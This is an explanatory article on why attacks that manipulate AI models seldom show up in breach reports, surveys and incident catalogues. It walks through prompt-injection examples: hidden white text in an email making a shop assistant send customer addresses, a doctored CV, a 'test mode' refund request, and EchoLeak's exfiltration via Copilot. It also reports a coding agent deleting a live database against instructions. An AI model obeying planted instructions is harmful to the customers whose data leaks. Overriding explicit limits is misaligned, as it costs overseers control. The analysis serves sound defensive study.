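# Why attacks that manipulate AI models rarely appear in breach statistics

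## What model-level exploitation is and how an event becomes a statistic

Model-level exploitation means manipulating an AI system's model to get a harmful result. The attacker does this through the model's text or image inputs, its training data, or a long series of queries, without breaking the software around the model. Much of the current concern is about large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Companies use them to answer customers, sort mail and write code. Developers call such a model an agent when it can also use tools, for example to search an inbox, run a program or issue a refund.

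Security firms and researchers regularly publish counts of security incidents and breaches. In these counts, an incident is an event that compromises a system or its data, and a breach is an incident in which investigators confirm that data reached someone who should not have it. Few of the recorded events trace back to a manipulated AI model, although such attacks work in tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models. Either the attacks are rare outside tests, or they happen and nobody records them.

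### Two attacks on one assistant

A hypothetical online furniture shop has a customer-service assistant. Customers chat with it on the shop's website, and every morning an employee tells it to work through the overnight email. It can look up orders and send replies.

Suppose first that the programmer who built the chat window made a mistake. The window fetches order details from a web address that ends in the order number, and nothing checks whether the order belongs to the customer who is asking. An attacker changes 1041 to 1042, sees a stranger's name and address, and writes a short script to collect the next five thousand orders. This is a conventional flaw, in the same category as a stolen password or an exposed database, and the language model plays no part in it. Once somebody notices the missing check, a programmer can add it in an afternoon, and the web server's log contains evidence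 of the attack in the form of five thousand requests from one account.

Now suppose that the code is sound. The attacker emails a complaint about a wobbly table and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up the ten latest orders and put the delivery addresses in the reply. When the employee starts the assistant, it reads the hidden text along with the complaint, looks up the ten orders and sends the addresses to the attacker. The assistant had permission to read orders and send email, so no alarm goes off, and the log records one incoming email, ten lookups and one outgoing email.

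A programmer cannot fix the second flaw the way she fixes the first. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which settle in advance which part of a request is command and which is data, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such division. It receives the shop's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can train a model to give some text priority, which makes the attack harder, but David C thinks nobody may ever rule it out completely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,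 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, also traces the weakness to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, though it more readily likens prompt injection to SQL injection.

Attacks that manipulate a model are hard to count because, unlike attacks on faulty software, they leave no broken component for an investigator to find. An event can involve an AI product and still be conventional. For example, a thief who logs in to a shop's AI assistant with a stolen staff password has exploited the password, not the model.

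### The main kinds of attack

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that exploits the combining of untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. It is direct when the attacker is the user, as when someone opens the shop's chat window and types that the assistant is now in test mode and should approve every refund. It is indirect when the attacker plants the text in something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The wobbly-table email is an indirect injection, as is David C's example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In the CV example, no data leaves the recruiter's system, so the attack could not count as a breach however well it was documented.

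A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse. A customer jailbreaks a shop's AI assistant if they get it to draft a fake letter from a bank, perhaps by giving it a character to play. The shop loses nothing and may never learn of the letter.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to shape the model's later behavior. If the shop retrains its assistant on past chats, an attacker could submit many conversations in which an odd phrase leads to a refund, then use the phrase months later. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world but list several documented cases. One is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down within 24 hours because users had taught it to misbehave.

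Model inversion and model extraction both work by querying a model. In inversion, the attacker uses the model's answers to reconstruct what typical examples in its training data looked like. The result resembles the data but does not reproduce it exactly. In extraction, the attacker uses the answers to learn how the model works inside or to build a substitute that performs about as well. Any single query can look like a customer's, and the attack leaves the owner's model and data in place.

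### Five steps from exploit to statistic

After an exploit succeeds, five more things have to happen before it appears in any statistics. First, a record has to survive that would let an investigator tell what happened. For the furniture shop, this means the full email, including the white text, and a log of what the assistant looked up and sent. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. Record-keeping often falls short even for conventional attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's cases at Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, describes intruders who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days. Standard policy is to keep logs for 90 days, so the victims could no longer see how the intruders had got in.

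Someone also has to notice the harm. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox instructs the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Where the attack worked, the user got an ordinary-looking summary. The harm comes when the deadline passes, and by then it looks as if the user overlooked the email.

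Luck plays a part in whether people notice attempts to manipulate AI models. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer whose routine queries to Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, began to fail. When he examined the responses, he found instructions asking his AI agent for the computer's login name, its public IP address and the agent's own operating instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against automated abuse and promised to stop. If the queries had kept working, he would have had little reason to look. Nothing so far shows that any agent sent the data, and the company has not said whether it received any, so it remains unclear whether any harm occurred.

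People can know of a harm without knowing its cause. Suppose a fraudster calls one of the shop's customers and knows her address and what she bought. The shop would look for a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a leak at the courier firm, and might settle on one of these. Investigators can't always find the cause in ordinary cases either. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the full report behind Kutscher's summary, bases its ranking of the ways intruders got in only on investigations where the firm could identify one.

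Even if the shop works out what happened, the event will not be counted unless the shop tells someone who compiles records, such as a regulator, an incident-response firm, a survey team or the editors of a public catalogue. Breach-notification laws generally concern exposed personal data, so they would not require the recruiter who received the doctored CV to report it.

Finally, the compiler has to code the event as model-level. The main patterns in the *2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's yearly breach report, are system intrusion, social engineering, basic web application attacks, miscellaneous errors and privilege misuse. The shop's leak could plausibly fall under several of these, and a reader couldn't tell from any of the names that someone had manipulated a model. Compilers who do look for such events must also decide how to count them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues,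 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 records of events involving AI agents, compiled under sensible rules that each lower the count. In one event, researchers used a crafted email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data in June 2025. The researchers' paper had "real-world exploit" in its title, but Kumar and colleagues filed the event as demonstrated, not as realised harm, because nobody had documented harm to a customer. They also enter a whole campaign as a single record, and they set aside 52 leads for which they had no retrievable source.

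### The arithmetic

The chances at the five steps multiply. Write *p*₁ for the chance that a trace survives, *p*₂ for the chance that someone notices harm when a trace has survived, and so on, each step conditional on the ones before it. The detection probability, meaning the chance that an exploit ends up in the statistic, is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the formula holds whether or not the steps are independent. If every step has a 50% chance, *P* is 0.5 to the fifth power, about 3%, or one exploit in 32. The 50% is an assumption for illustration, and many cases would still be lost with a higher figure.

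| Step | Left of 1,000 exploits at 50% a step | Left of 1,000 exploits at 90% a step |
|---|---|---|
| A trace survives | 500 | 900 |
| Someone notices harm | 250 | 810 |
| An investigator traces the harm to a manipulated model | 125 | 729 |
| Someone reports it to a compiler of records | 62.5 | 656 |
| The compiler codes it as model-level | 31 | 590 |

A single weak step is enough to keep most events out of the statistic. If four steps each have a 90% chance of success but there is only a 10% chance that anyone notices harm, *P* falls to 6.6%, and perfect reporting and coding would raise it only to about 8%.

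Ransomware is much more likely to reach the statistic under the same calculation. This malicious software encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them, which requires telling the victim. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 44% of victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker, compared with 10% in other cases. In most of the remaining ransomware cases, the victim's own staff found the intrusion. Locked files and a ransom note make the first three steps almost certain. If reporting and coding still have a 50% chance each, a quarter of ransomware attacks reach the statistic, eight times the share for model-level exploits at 50% a step. At those rates, 125 ransomware attacks and 1,000 model-level exploits would each produce about 31 records, and a reader would think the two were equally common.

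Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that someone noticed, so they cannot show how many attacks of any kind, including ransomware, went unnoticed. Attacks that don't target AI models can also stay hidden for months. In the same data, the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days before anyone detected it. An attacker who gets data out of a model could also announce the theft and demand money. The shop would then know that it had lost its customers' addresses, but the attacker would not need to reveal the method, and the shop might still blame a compromised password.

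### Rare or unseen

One reason to think these attacks are rare is that attackers have easier methods. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from human and systemic failures. That judgement draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation. It covers AI in general, including attackers' own use of it, but a wave of model-level breaches would be hard to reconcile with it. In the competition, about 3% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The competitors could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker seldom has. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks,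 which would fit an early stage of criminal use. David C also wrote that a wave of breaches "may follow", as with SQL injection, which peaked more than a decade after it was first described.

The argument that these attacks go unseen rests on the five steps an event must pass through to become a statistic. It also applies to some of the evidence that they are rare, since Mandiant investigates incidents its clients have noticed. Other compilers report quite different numbers. In IBM's study of data breaches (2026), roughly one in five organisations reported an attack on AI models or applications, a category that can include conventional flaws in AI products.

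Exploits might be uncommon and still go mostly unrecorded. If each step from event to statistic had a 90% chance of happening, ten recorded exploits would represent about 17 real ones, and if each had a 50% chance, they would represent 320. The count alone is therefore very weak evidence of how common exploits are. Evidence from breach reports, published cases, logs, experiments or web scans has to be compared with what we would expect to see if attacks were rare and if they were common but hidden. We would expect an empty column in a breach report in either case, so it doesn't favour one explanation over the other. A search is more informative if it covers a place where the attacks would show up and the searcher knows roughly how many it would miss. If such a search finds few attacks, that is evidence that they are rare.

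## What breach reports and company surveys record

Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes one of the breach counts that security people quote most often. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the 19th yearly edition, covers November 2024 to October 2025 and contains 31,861 incidents, of which 22,625 were confirmed breaches. The cases come from almost a hundred organisations, including incident-response firms, police forces, cyber insurers and national cyber agencies, as well as from Verizon's own investigations and incidents that have become public.

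Verizon also collects records in bulk from large extortion campaigns and ransomware gang activity, which favours crimes that the perpetrators publicise. Ransomware features in 48% of the breaches, and Verizon warns that an attack type with so many available samples can be overrepresented. Gangs also repost old breaches and make up new ones. Only about 9% of the median gang's publicised victims appear to have paid, a share low enough for Verizon to suspect invented entries. The count can therefore overstate attacks that criminals publicise and miss attacks that nobody announces.

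Verizon counts an event only if someone has confirmed a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that data or a system did not stay private, correct or accessible. A coder must also be able to name at least one kind of action behind the event. The record needs at least seven coded details, unless the event is a confirmed breach or a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. Verizon leaves out harm to private individuals that is unconnected to a loss at an organisation, so it would not count a case in which someone's own email assistant leaked her inbox.

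Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data is confirmed. Of 525 incidents involving lost or stolen equipment, only 88 counted as breaches, and Verizon thinks one reason is that victims could not tell whether anybody had read the data. Similarly, a company that finds a suspicious instruction in an old email, but kept no record of what its AI assistant sent in reply, cannot tell whether data was disclosed.

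### Where a manipulated model would go

Verizon codes every case using VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), a free scheme for recording who acted, how, on which asset and with what effect. VERIS sorts actions into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental.

In the furniture shop example, hidden white text in an email made the assistant send out ten customers' addresses. The actor is external and the effect is a loss of confidentiality, but the action is harder to classify. The social category doesn't fit, although the email works much like a confidence trick, because VERIS defines social actions as ones that exploit people and pairs them with the asset "Person". Verizon's gloss on that asset includes the joke "No AI chatbots allowed", which is consistent with the definitions. Hacking means getting at information without authorisation,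 or beyond it, by thwarting a logical security mechanism. That fits loosely, since the assistant had permission to read the orders and send the reply. Someone coding the incident would probably settle for hacking on a server, the same two codes as for a thief who logs in to the shop's website with a stolen password.

VERIS divides its seven categories into finer labels called varieties, such as SQL injection and brute force. None of the varieties that Verizon discusses describes a manipulated model. A coder who knew the cause could enter "Other", which stands for a known value outside the list. If the investigators never found the cause, the coder would enter "Unknown", and Verizon drops unknowns from the sample for that question. "Other" is the second most common action variety in this year's breaches. Verizon writes that these cases are nothing exotic, only hacking and malware that contributors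 could not classify because they saw too little of the case. That may well be right, but investigators with so little information could not recognise a manipulated model either.

Verizon does revise the scheme, and its figures change as a result. This year its coders began to file remote-access equipment under network devices instead of servers, which alone raised the previous year's share of breaches involving network devices from 0.3% to 1.5%. Adding a label for manipulated models might reveal cases in existing records. If it revealed almost none, that would be evidence that such cases are rare.

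Another widely used list, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public catalogue of kinds of software weakness and already has an entry, number 1427, with "prompt injection" as an alternative name. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of the entry hosted by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, lists how common the weakness is in AI systems as "Undetermined".

### What Verizon does report about AI

The DBIR discusses AI at length, but nearly all of that discussion is about two subjects other than attacks that manipulate AI models. One is attackers who use AI as a tool. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups it had taken action against for malicious use between March 2025 and February 2026. The median one had sought help with 15 different techniques, and the busiest with 40 or 50. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that Verizon found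 at most one known piece of malicious software that used them. Verizon concludes that AI mostly speeds up attacks that defenders already know.

Some of these attackers may have jailbroken the model to get its help, but Verizon sorted the cases by the technique the attackers asked about and did not report how they got past any refusals. The month-by-month review at the back mentions, under February 2025, that attackers who tried to jailbreak DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, into writing malicious code succeeded every time. Verizon gives no count of incidents that followed.

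The other subject is employees, 45% of whom now use AI regularly on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Of these users, 67% do so through a personal account. In data from software that detects sensitive material leaving a company, unauthorised AI use has become the third most common non-malicious action. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) applies the 45% to "unapproved" AI, but in the full report the figure covers approved use as well. In either version, when an employee pastes source code into a chatbot, the employee moves the data and nobody has manipulated the model.

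The DBIR also contains some good evidence that attackers seldom need to manipulate a model. It reports that criminals selling access to companies that have already been broken into typically charge about $700 for an ordinary user's account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. Many known software flaws also remain open, as organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical ones on the US government's list of flaws under attack, and the median full fix took 43 days. An attacker who wants a company's files can buy a working login, whereas an instruction hidden for a model might do nothing. The comparison is weaker for a thief who only wants a refund or an applicant who wants an interview, because neither needs that much access.

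### What the law makes companies report

Verizon learns of some breaches because a law required the victim to report them. This affects the figures for public administration, where staff mistakes, mostly letters and emails sent to the wrong person, account for 31% of breaches, compared with just under 9% across all sectors. Verizon points out that few contributors cover this sector and that governments often have to report more kinds of incident than private firms do, so officials may not make more mistakes than staff elsewhere.

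In the EU, the main duty to report breaches comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorised disclosure or access. An organisation must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An organisation therefore doesn't have to report a leak that nobody notices.

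Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications, to report "serious incidents". These are incidents or malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring. Until those rules apply, the Article 73 duty has little practical effect. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

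Two American state laws apply to developers of the largest models but not to businesses that use them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or after a developer loses control of a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Of the duties in these three AI laws, only the one in Article 55 was in force during the twelve months that Verizon's figures cover, and only for the last three months.

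Three events show how little of this applies to model-level exploitation on an everyday scale.

| Event | GDPR | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Verizon's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes a shop's assistant forward customers' emails to an attacker | Report, unless risk to people is unlikely | No duty for the shop; ordinary customer service is not a high-risk use | No duty | Breach |
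| Hidden text in a CV puts one applicant at the top of a recruiter's ranking | Probably no duty | High-risk use, but a duty only if the result infringes fundamental-rights law | No duty | Incident at most |
| A chat message persuades a shop's assistant to approve an undeserved refund | No duty | No duty | No duty | Incident at most |

Even the leaked emails might go unreported. If they contained a supplier's prices and nothing about identifiable people, the GDPR would not apply. If they did contain personal data, the shop could report what leaked and whose data it was before it knew how the attacker had obtained it. The authority might never learn that a model had been manipulated.

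A lawyer could argue that the ranking involves a personal data breach, because the applicant's score is personal data and someone has unlawfully altered it. But the score belongs to the applicant who altered it, and the applicants further down lose an interview without anyone seeing or changing their data. The refund is the simplest of the three cases, because the shop has lost some money and has no duty to notify anyone. Both the ranking and the refund could count as a loss of integrity under Verizon's definitions, but Verizon could include them only if someone reported them.

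### What IBM learned by asking

Surveys can cover incidents that no law requires companies to make public. For IBM's yearly study of breach costs, the research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the study used interviews and covered 16 countries and 17 industries. Companies have reason to be franker in such interviews than in a public notice, and they can mention leaks they judged too minor to report.

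In IBM's study, 21% of organisations reported an attack on AI models or applications, up from 13% in the 2025 edition, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. With about 600 organisations in each year, that is a rise from roughly 78 to roughly 126. IBM's best-known AI figure, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", refers to the attackers' own tools, mostly deepfake impersonation and malware, rather than to attacks on models.

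Chance would rarely produce such a jump between two random samples of that size, but these samples aren't random, and factors other than attackers' behavior could have raised the number. More companies had AI systems to attack in the second year. More of the people interviewed had probably heard of the attacks, too, since the 2025 edition was the first to ask about AI security, according to Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025).

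In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of respondents said attackers had compromised their AI, and a further 8% did not know. The true share that year was therefore between 13% and 21%, assuming everyone who answered yes or no was right. But a company that has never looked for a hidden instruction can sincerely answer no even if it was attacked.

The answers also mix exploitation of the models themselves with conventional flaws in AI products. According to an IBM press release (2026), the most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data) and badly configured cloud systems, at 27% each. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for their AI. IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses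 in the companies' wider systems, not from flaws in a particular model. The overall figure of one in five is therefore not a count of manipulated models.

If IBM listed prompt injection among the same causes, its share can be no higher than that of the most common cause, which was 27% of about 126 organisations, or about 34. The same limit applies to model inversion, the reconstruction of training data.

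### The two averages

IBM also reported that organisations that suffered model inversion lost $6.07 million on average and those that suffered prompt injection lost $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Neither IBM's release nor its article on the findings gives the number of cases behind either average, but the estimate above means it cannot be large.

An average based on few cases is fragile, especially for losses, because one very large loss can raise it sharply. If 20 organisations reported a prompt injection, and 19 lost $3 million each while one lost $60.8 million, the average would be $5.89 million, about twice what each of the 19 lost. Without the largest loss, prompt injection would look cheaper than an ordinary breach.

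*Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, explains why surveys can badly misestimate cybercrime losses. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so even a sample that represents the population well can misrepresent the losses, depending on whether it includes one of those few. Errors also don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero to offset an answer that is far too high. In a survey of 1,000 people, one unchecked claim of a $50,000 loss adds $50 to the average, which becomes $10 billion when multiplied by 200 million adults. Florêncio and Herley found signs that one or two answers supplied most of the total in many of the surveys they examined.

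IBM's study avoids the worst of these problems. It does not extrapolate its averages to a whole economy, and in past editions Ponemon has left very large breaches out of the calculation. Respondents also estimate their costs item by item instead of giving one total. But an average for a single type of attack still comes from a small part of the sample, and companies can only estimate the business they lost.

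Respondents also decide for themselves what kind of attack they suffered, which matters more than the cost for anyone counting attacks. An ordinary company would probably not detect model inversion, for example, because the attacker's queries can look like a customer's. It is much more likely to notice a chatbot disclosing someone else's details. Often the chatbot has retrieved those details from a connected database with no access check, which is a conventional flaw, but a manager who has read about model inversion might well report it as that. Companies can just as easily make the opposite mistake, such as attributing the effects of an injected instruction to a compromised plug-in. IBM's published figures do not show which mistake is more common.

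Finally, every organisation in the study had already suffered a data breach. The one in five that reported an attack on AI is therefore a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. If 5% of all companies had a breach in a given year, and IBM's sample were typical of them, 1% of all companies would have had both a breach and an attack on their AI. The sample also leaves out companies whose only incident was a skewed ranking or an undeserved refund, because neither is a data breach. IBM's interviews can thus reveal a leak that stayed out of the public record, but they are little help with the wrong decisions that the law also does not cover.

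Despite these faults, the survey is evidence against the strongest version of the "rare" view, because IBM could not have published an average for prompt injection unless some of the 602 had reported it. Suppose only two of them really had experienced it, and the others misnamed their attacks. At the same rate, about 75 of Verizon's 22,625 breaches would involve prompt injection. Ten real cases among the 602 would imply about 375, and 34, the ceiling, would imply nearly 1,300. The two samples differ in makeup and dates, so these figures illustrate scale and are not estimates. But any of these totals could be recorded in the DBIR under hacking or "Other" without a reader noticing. Outsiders cannot check most of the records, because contributors remove whatever might identify a victim and Verizon itself often lacks the finer details.

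## What published cases and incident catalogues show

Published cases are easier to check than the anonymous records behind a breach report, because a reader can look up each case's source and see who found the weakness. The most detailed catalogue for AI agents is the Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, academic papers, news stories and court records. They found 602 candidates and had 487 records after merging duplicates.

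Kumar and colleagues recorded how each event became public separately from whether it harmed anyone. They counted harm as realised only if a real party suffered a real consequence.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (the finder warns the vendor, usually before publishing) | 199 | 2 |
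| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations supply 285 records, or 59% of the catalogue, and only five of those involved realised harm. Of the other 202 records, 179 did. The five unusual cases include a research demonstration in which code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented, and a disclosure in which somebody had used an exposed credential to publish an unauthorised version of a software package.

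Safety failures usually come to light because the damage is obvious. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a software-development platform, reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Nobody had manipulated the model, so this was not model-level exploitation. A few of the 92 could still be unrecognised attacks. If the text the agent read is gone, an action induced by an attacker looks the same as one the agent took unprompted.

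The full catalogue also includes self-driving cars and other physical machines, so Kumar and colleagues base their main results on 336 records in which a generative system, such as a language model, took the action itself. By their breakdown, 242 of these came from researchers and 56 were attacks or misuse in the wild, 44 of which did harm. Those 44 are the registry's closest equivalent to a count of successful model-level exploits, but they can also include malicious add-ons and agents that attackers ran for their own purposes. Each campaign gets only one record, so the 44 records could involve far more than 44 victims.

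A success rate of 44 in 56 is implausibly high for real attackers. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only about 3% of attempts worked. Some of the gap arises because the registry counts each campaign as a single record, and a campaign needs to succeed only once. The rest probably arises because failed attacks seldom become public. The registry's attacks in the wild are mostly ones that did visible damage, so it would also miss attacks whose damage nobody noticed.

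The split between researchers' findings and attacks in the wild is most lopsided for assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which mainly respond when a user asks them something. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 came from researchers and only three were attacks in the wild. For semi-autonomous agents, such as coding tools that run a series of commands without asking each time, 35 of 169 records were attacks in the wild. Attackers may prefer coding agents because these can run programs. Attacks on coding agents may also be easier to find, since malicious code often sits in a public repository, while a leak from someone's mailbox leaves no public trace. The registry's records can't be used to separate these explanations.

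### Who finds the weaknesses

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts track "who publishes, not who gets attacked". One website, the security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, supplies 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Leaving it out raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources, which supply half of the records, raises it to 40%. If Rehberger had published twice as many cases of the same kind, the share would have fallen to about 20% without any change in what attackers did.

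A much smaller list shows the same pattern. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, examines thirteen named incidents that became public from 2024 to 2026. Security firms found nine of them, individual researchers found two and a browser company found one. The researcher Rehberger and a security firm found variants of the remaining one.

| Discoverer | Product | Made public |
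|---|---|---|
| Aim Security | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | June 2025 |
| Cyberhaven | ChatGPT Atlas, a browser | October 2025 |
| HiddenLayer | Claude's computer-use feature; OpenClaw, an agent | October 2024; February 2026 |
| Legit Security | GitHub Copilot Chat | October 2025 |
| NeuralTrust | ChatGPT Atlas | October 2025 |
| Oasis Security | Claude's website | March 2026 |
| Orca Security | GitHub Copilot in Codespaces | February 2026 |
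| PromptArmor | Slack AI | August 2024 |
| Brave, which makes a competing browser | Perplexity's Comet browser | August 2025 |
| Johann Rehberger | GitHub Copilot | August 2025 |
| Guan, Liu and Zhong | Three coding agents | April 2026 |
| Rehberger and PromptArmor | Claude and Claude Cowork | October 2025 and January 2026 |

Damianakis and Psounis name no victim for any of the thirteen attacks. No customer discovered one after losing data, and no incident-response firm found one while investigating a breach. Damianakis and Psounis chose the cases to study how the attacks were worded, and they describe the set as small and biased towards systems connected to tools. The set therefore can't show how many victims exist.

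The absence of victims is still some evidence that these attacks are rare, because a security firm would get more publicity from announcing a real theft than from a demonstration. But the firms in the table were mostly testing products, often in accounts they controlled, where they would not see other people's losses. Firms that investigate breaches do see losses, but they often owe their clients confidentiality.

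### Why the registry gives no rate

Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate how often agents fail or come under attack. Calculating a rate would require the number of agents in use or tasks they carried out, which public disclosures don't include. Forty-four harmful attacks would be alarming in a million agent sessions but negligible in a hundred billion.

The incident count has problems too. A company that runs a good programme for reporting flaws appears in the registry more often than one that ignores reports, so the more careful company can look worse. Attacks that a safeguard stopped are seldom made public, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources do not establish how any safeguard performed. The registry also leaves out jailbreaks that only produce text, unless a concrete security or safety control failed, so it would exclude a case in which a customer got a shop's assistant to write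 a fake bank letter. The duplicates that Kumar and colleagues merged cannot be used to estimate how many events they missed, because their sources overlap and they did not sample them at random.

The coding is open to some doubt because one person assigned the first labels and a second checked them all while able to see the first person's decisions. Nobody has measured whether two people working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Neither point undermines the split between researchers' findings and field attacks, which is far too large for a few miscoded records to reverse.

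NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation safety is a close precedent for declining to give a rate. Pilots and others use it to report dangerous events, and NASA states that the reports cannot show the total frequency of such events or a stable trend. The reports can still show that a particular kind of failure happens. Kumar and colleagues intend their registry for that purpose, so that people who test agents can check which known failures their tests leave out.

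### EchoLeak and the meaning of "no evidence"

The best-known record in the registry is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Kumar and colleagues coded as "demonstrated" because it had no documented victim. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) notes that Aim sells security tools for AI products.

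The attack began with an email that read like ordinary business correspondence. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email as background material and followed the instructions in it. It put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the recipient's software send them to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and fixed it on its servers in May 2025. Microsoft and the researchers published their accounts on 11 June.

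Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Later accounts made stronger claims. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) cited the lack of evidence and concluded in the same sentence that the flaw "impacted no customers", and Reddy and Gujral wrote that the disclosure had "prevented harm". Microsoft's statement supports these claims only to the extent that its search would have found an attack, and BleepingComputer does not describe the search.

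Suppose there was a 20% chance, before Microsoft looked, that someone had exploited the flaw. If the search would have caught nine in ten such cases, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would have caught only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. The 20% is an assumption, but a poor search that finds nothing would change other starting estimates very little too.

Microsoft had a full description of the attack, and in the researchers' version the stolen data passed through one of its own services, where it could look for traces. However, the flaw stayed open for about four months after the report and for an unknown time before it, and another attacker might have used different wording or a different route. Records can also be missing. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* describes a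 separate Copilot flaw of this kind, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ShadowLeak, a similar research attack on ChatGPT, could escape the victim's own monitoring. EchoLeak probably did little or no harm, because it was so specialised and Microsoft learned of it so soon. But the label "demonstrated" doesn't support that judgement, because Kumar and colleagues would have coded the record the same way if a few customers had lost data without knowing it.

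### Cases that come from the news

Two larger collections cover AI of every kind and rely mainly on journalists. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in it. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of the contributors who described their methods had read about an incident and sent in the article. Editors then decide whether a submission describes a new incident or adds a report to an existing one.

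The AI Incident Database has also changed its rules for including cases. According to the database, the people who assembled an early set of cases searched Google, read promising links on the first three pages of results, and left out cases that were hypothetical, academic or caused no real harm. A near harm can now qualify, so a flaw that researchers found and a vendor fixed is more likely to be included.

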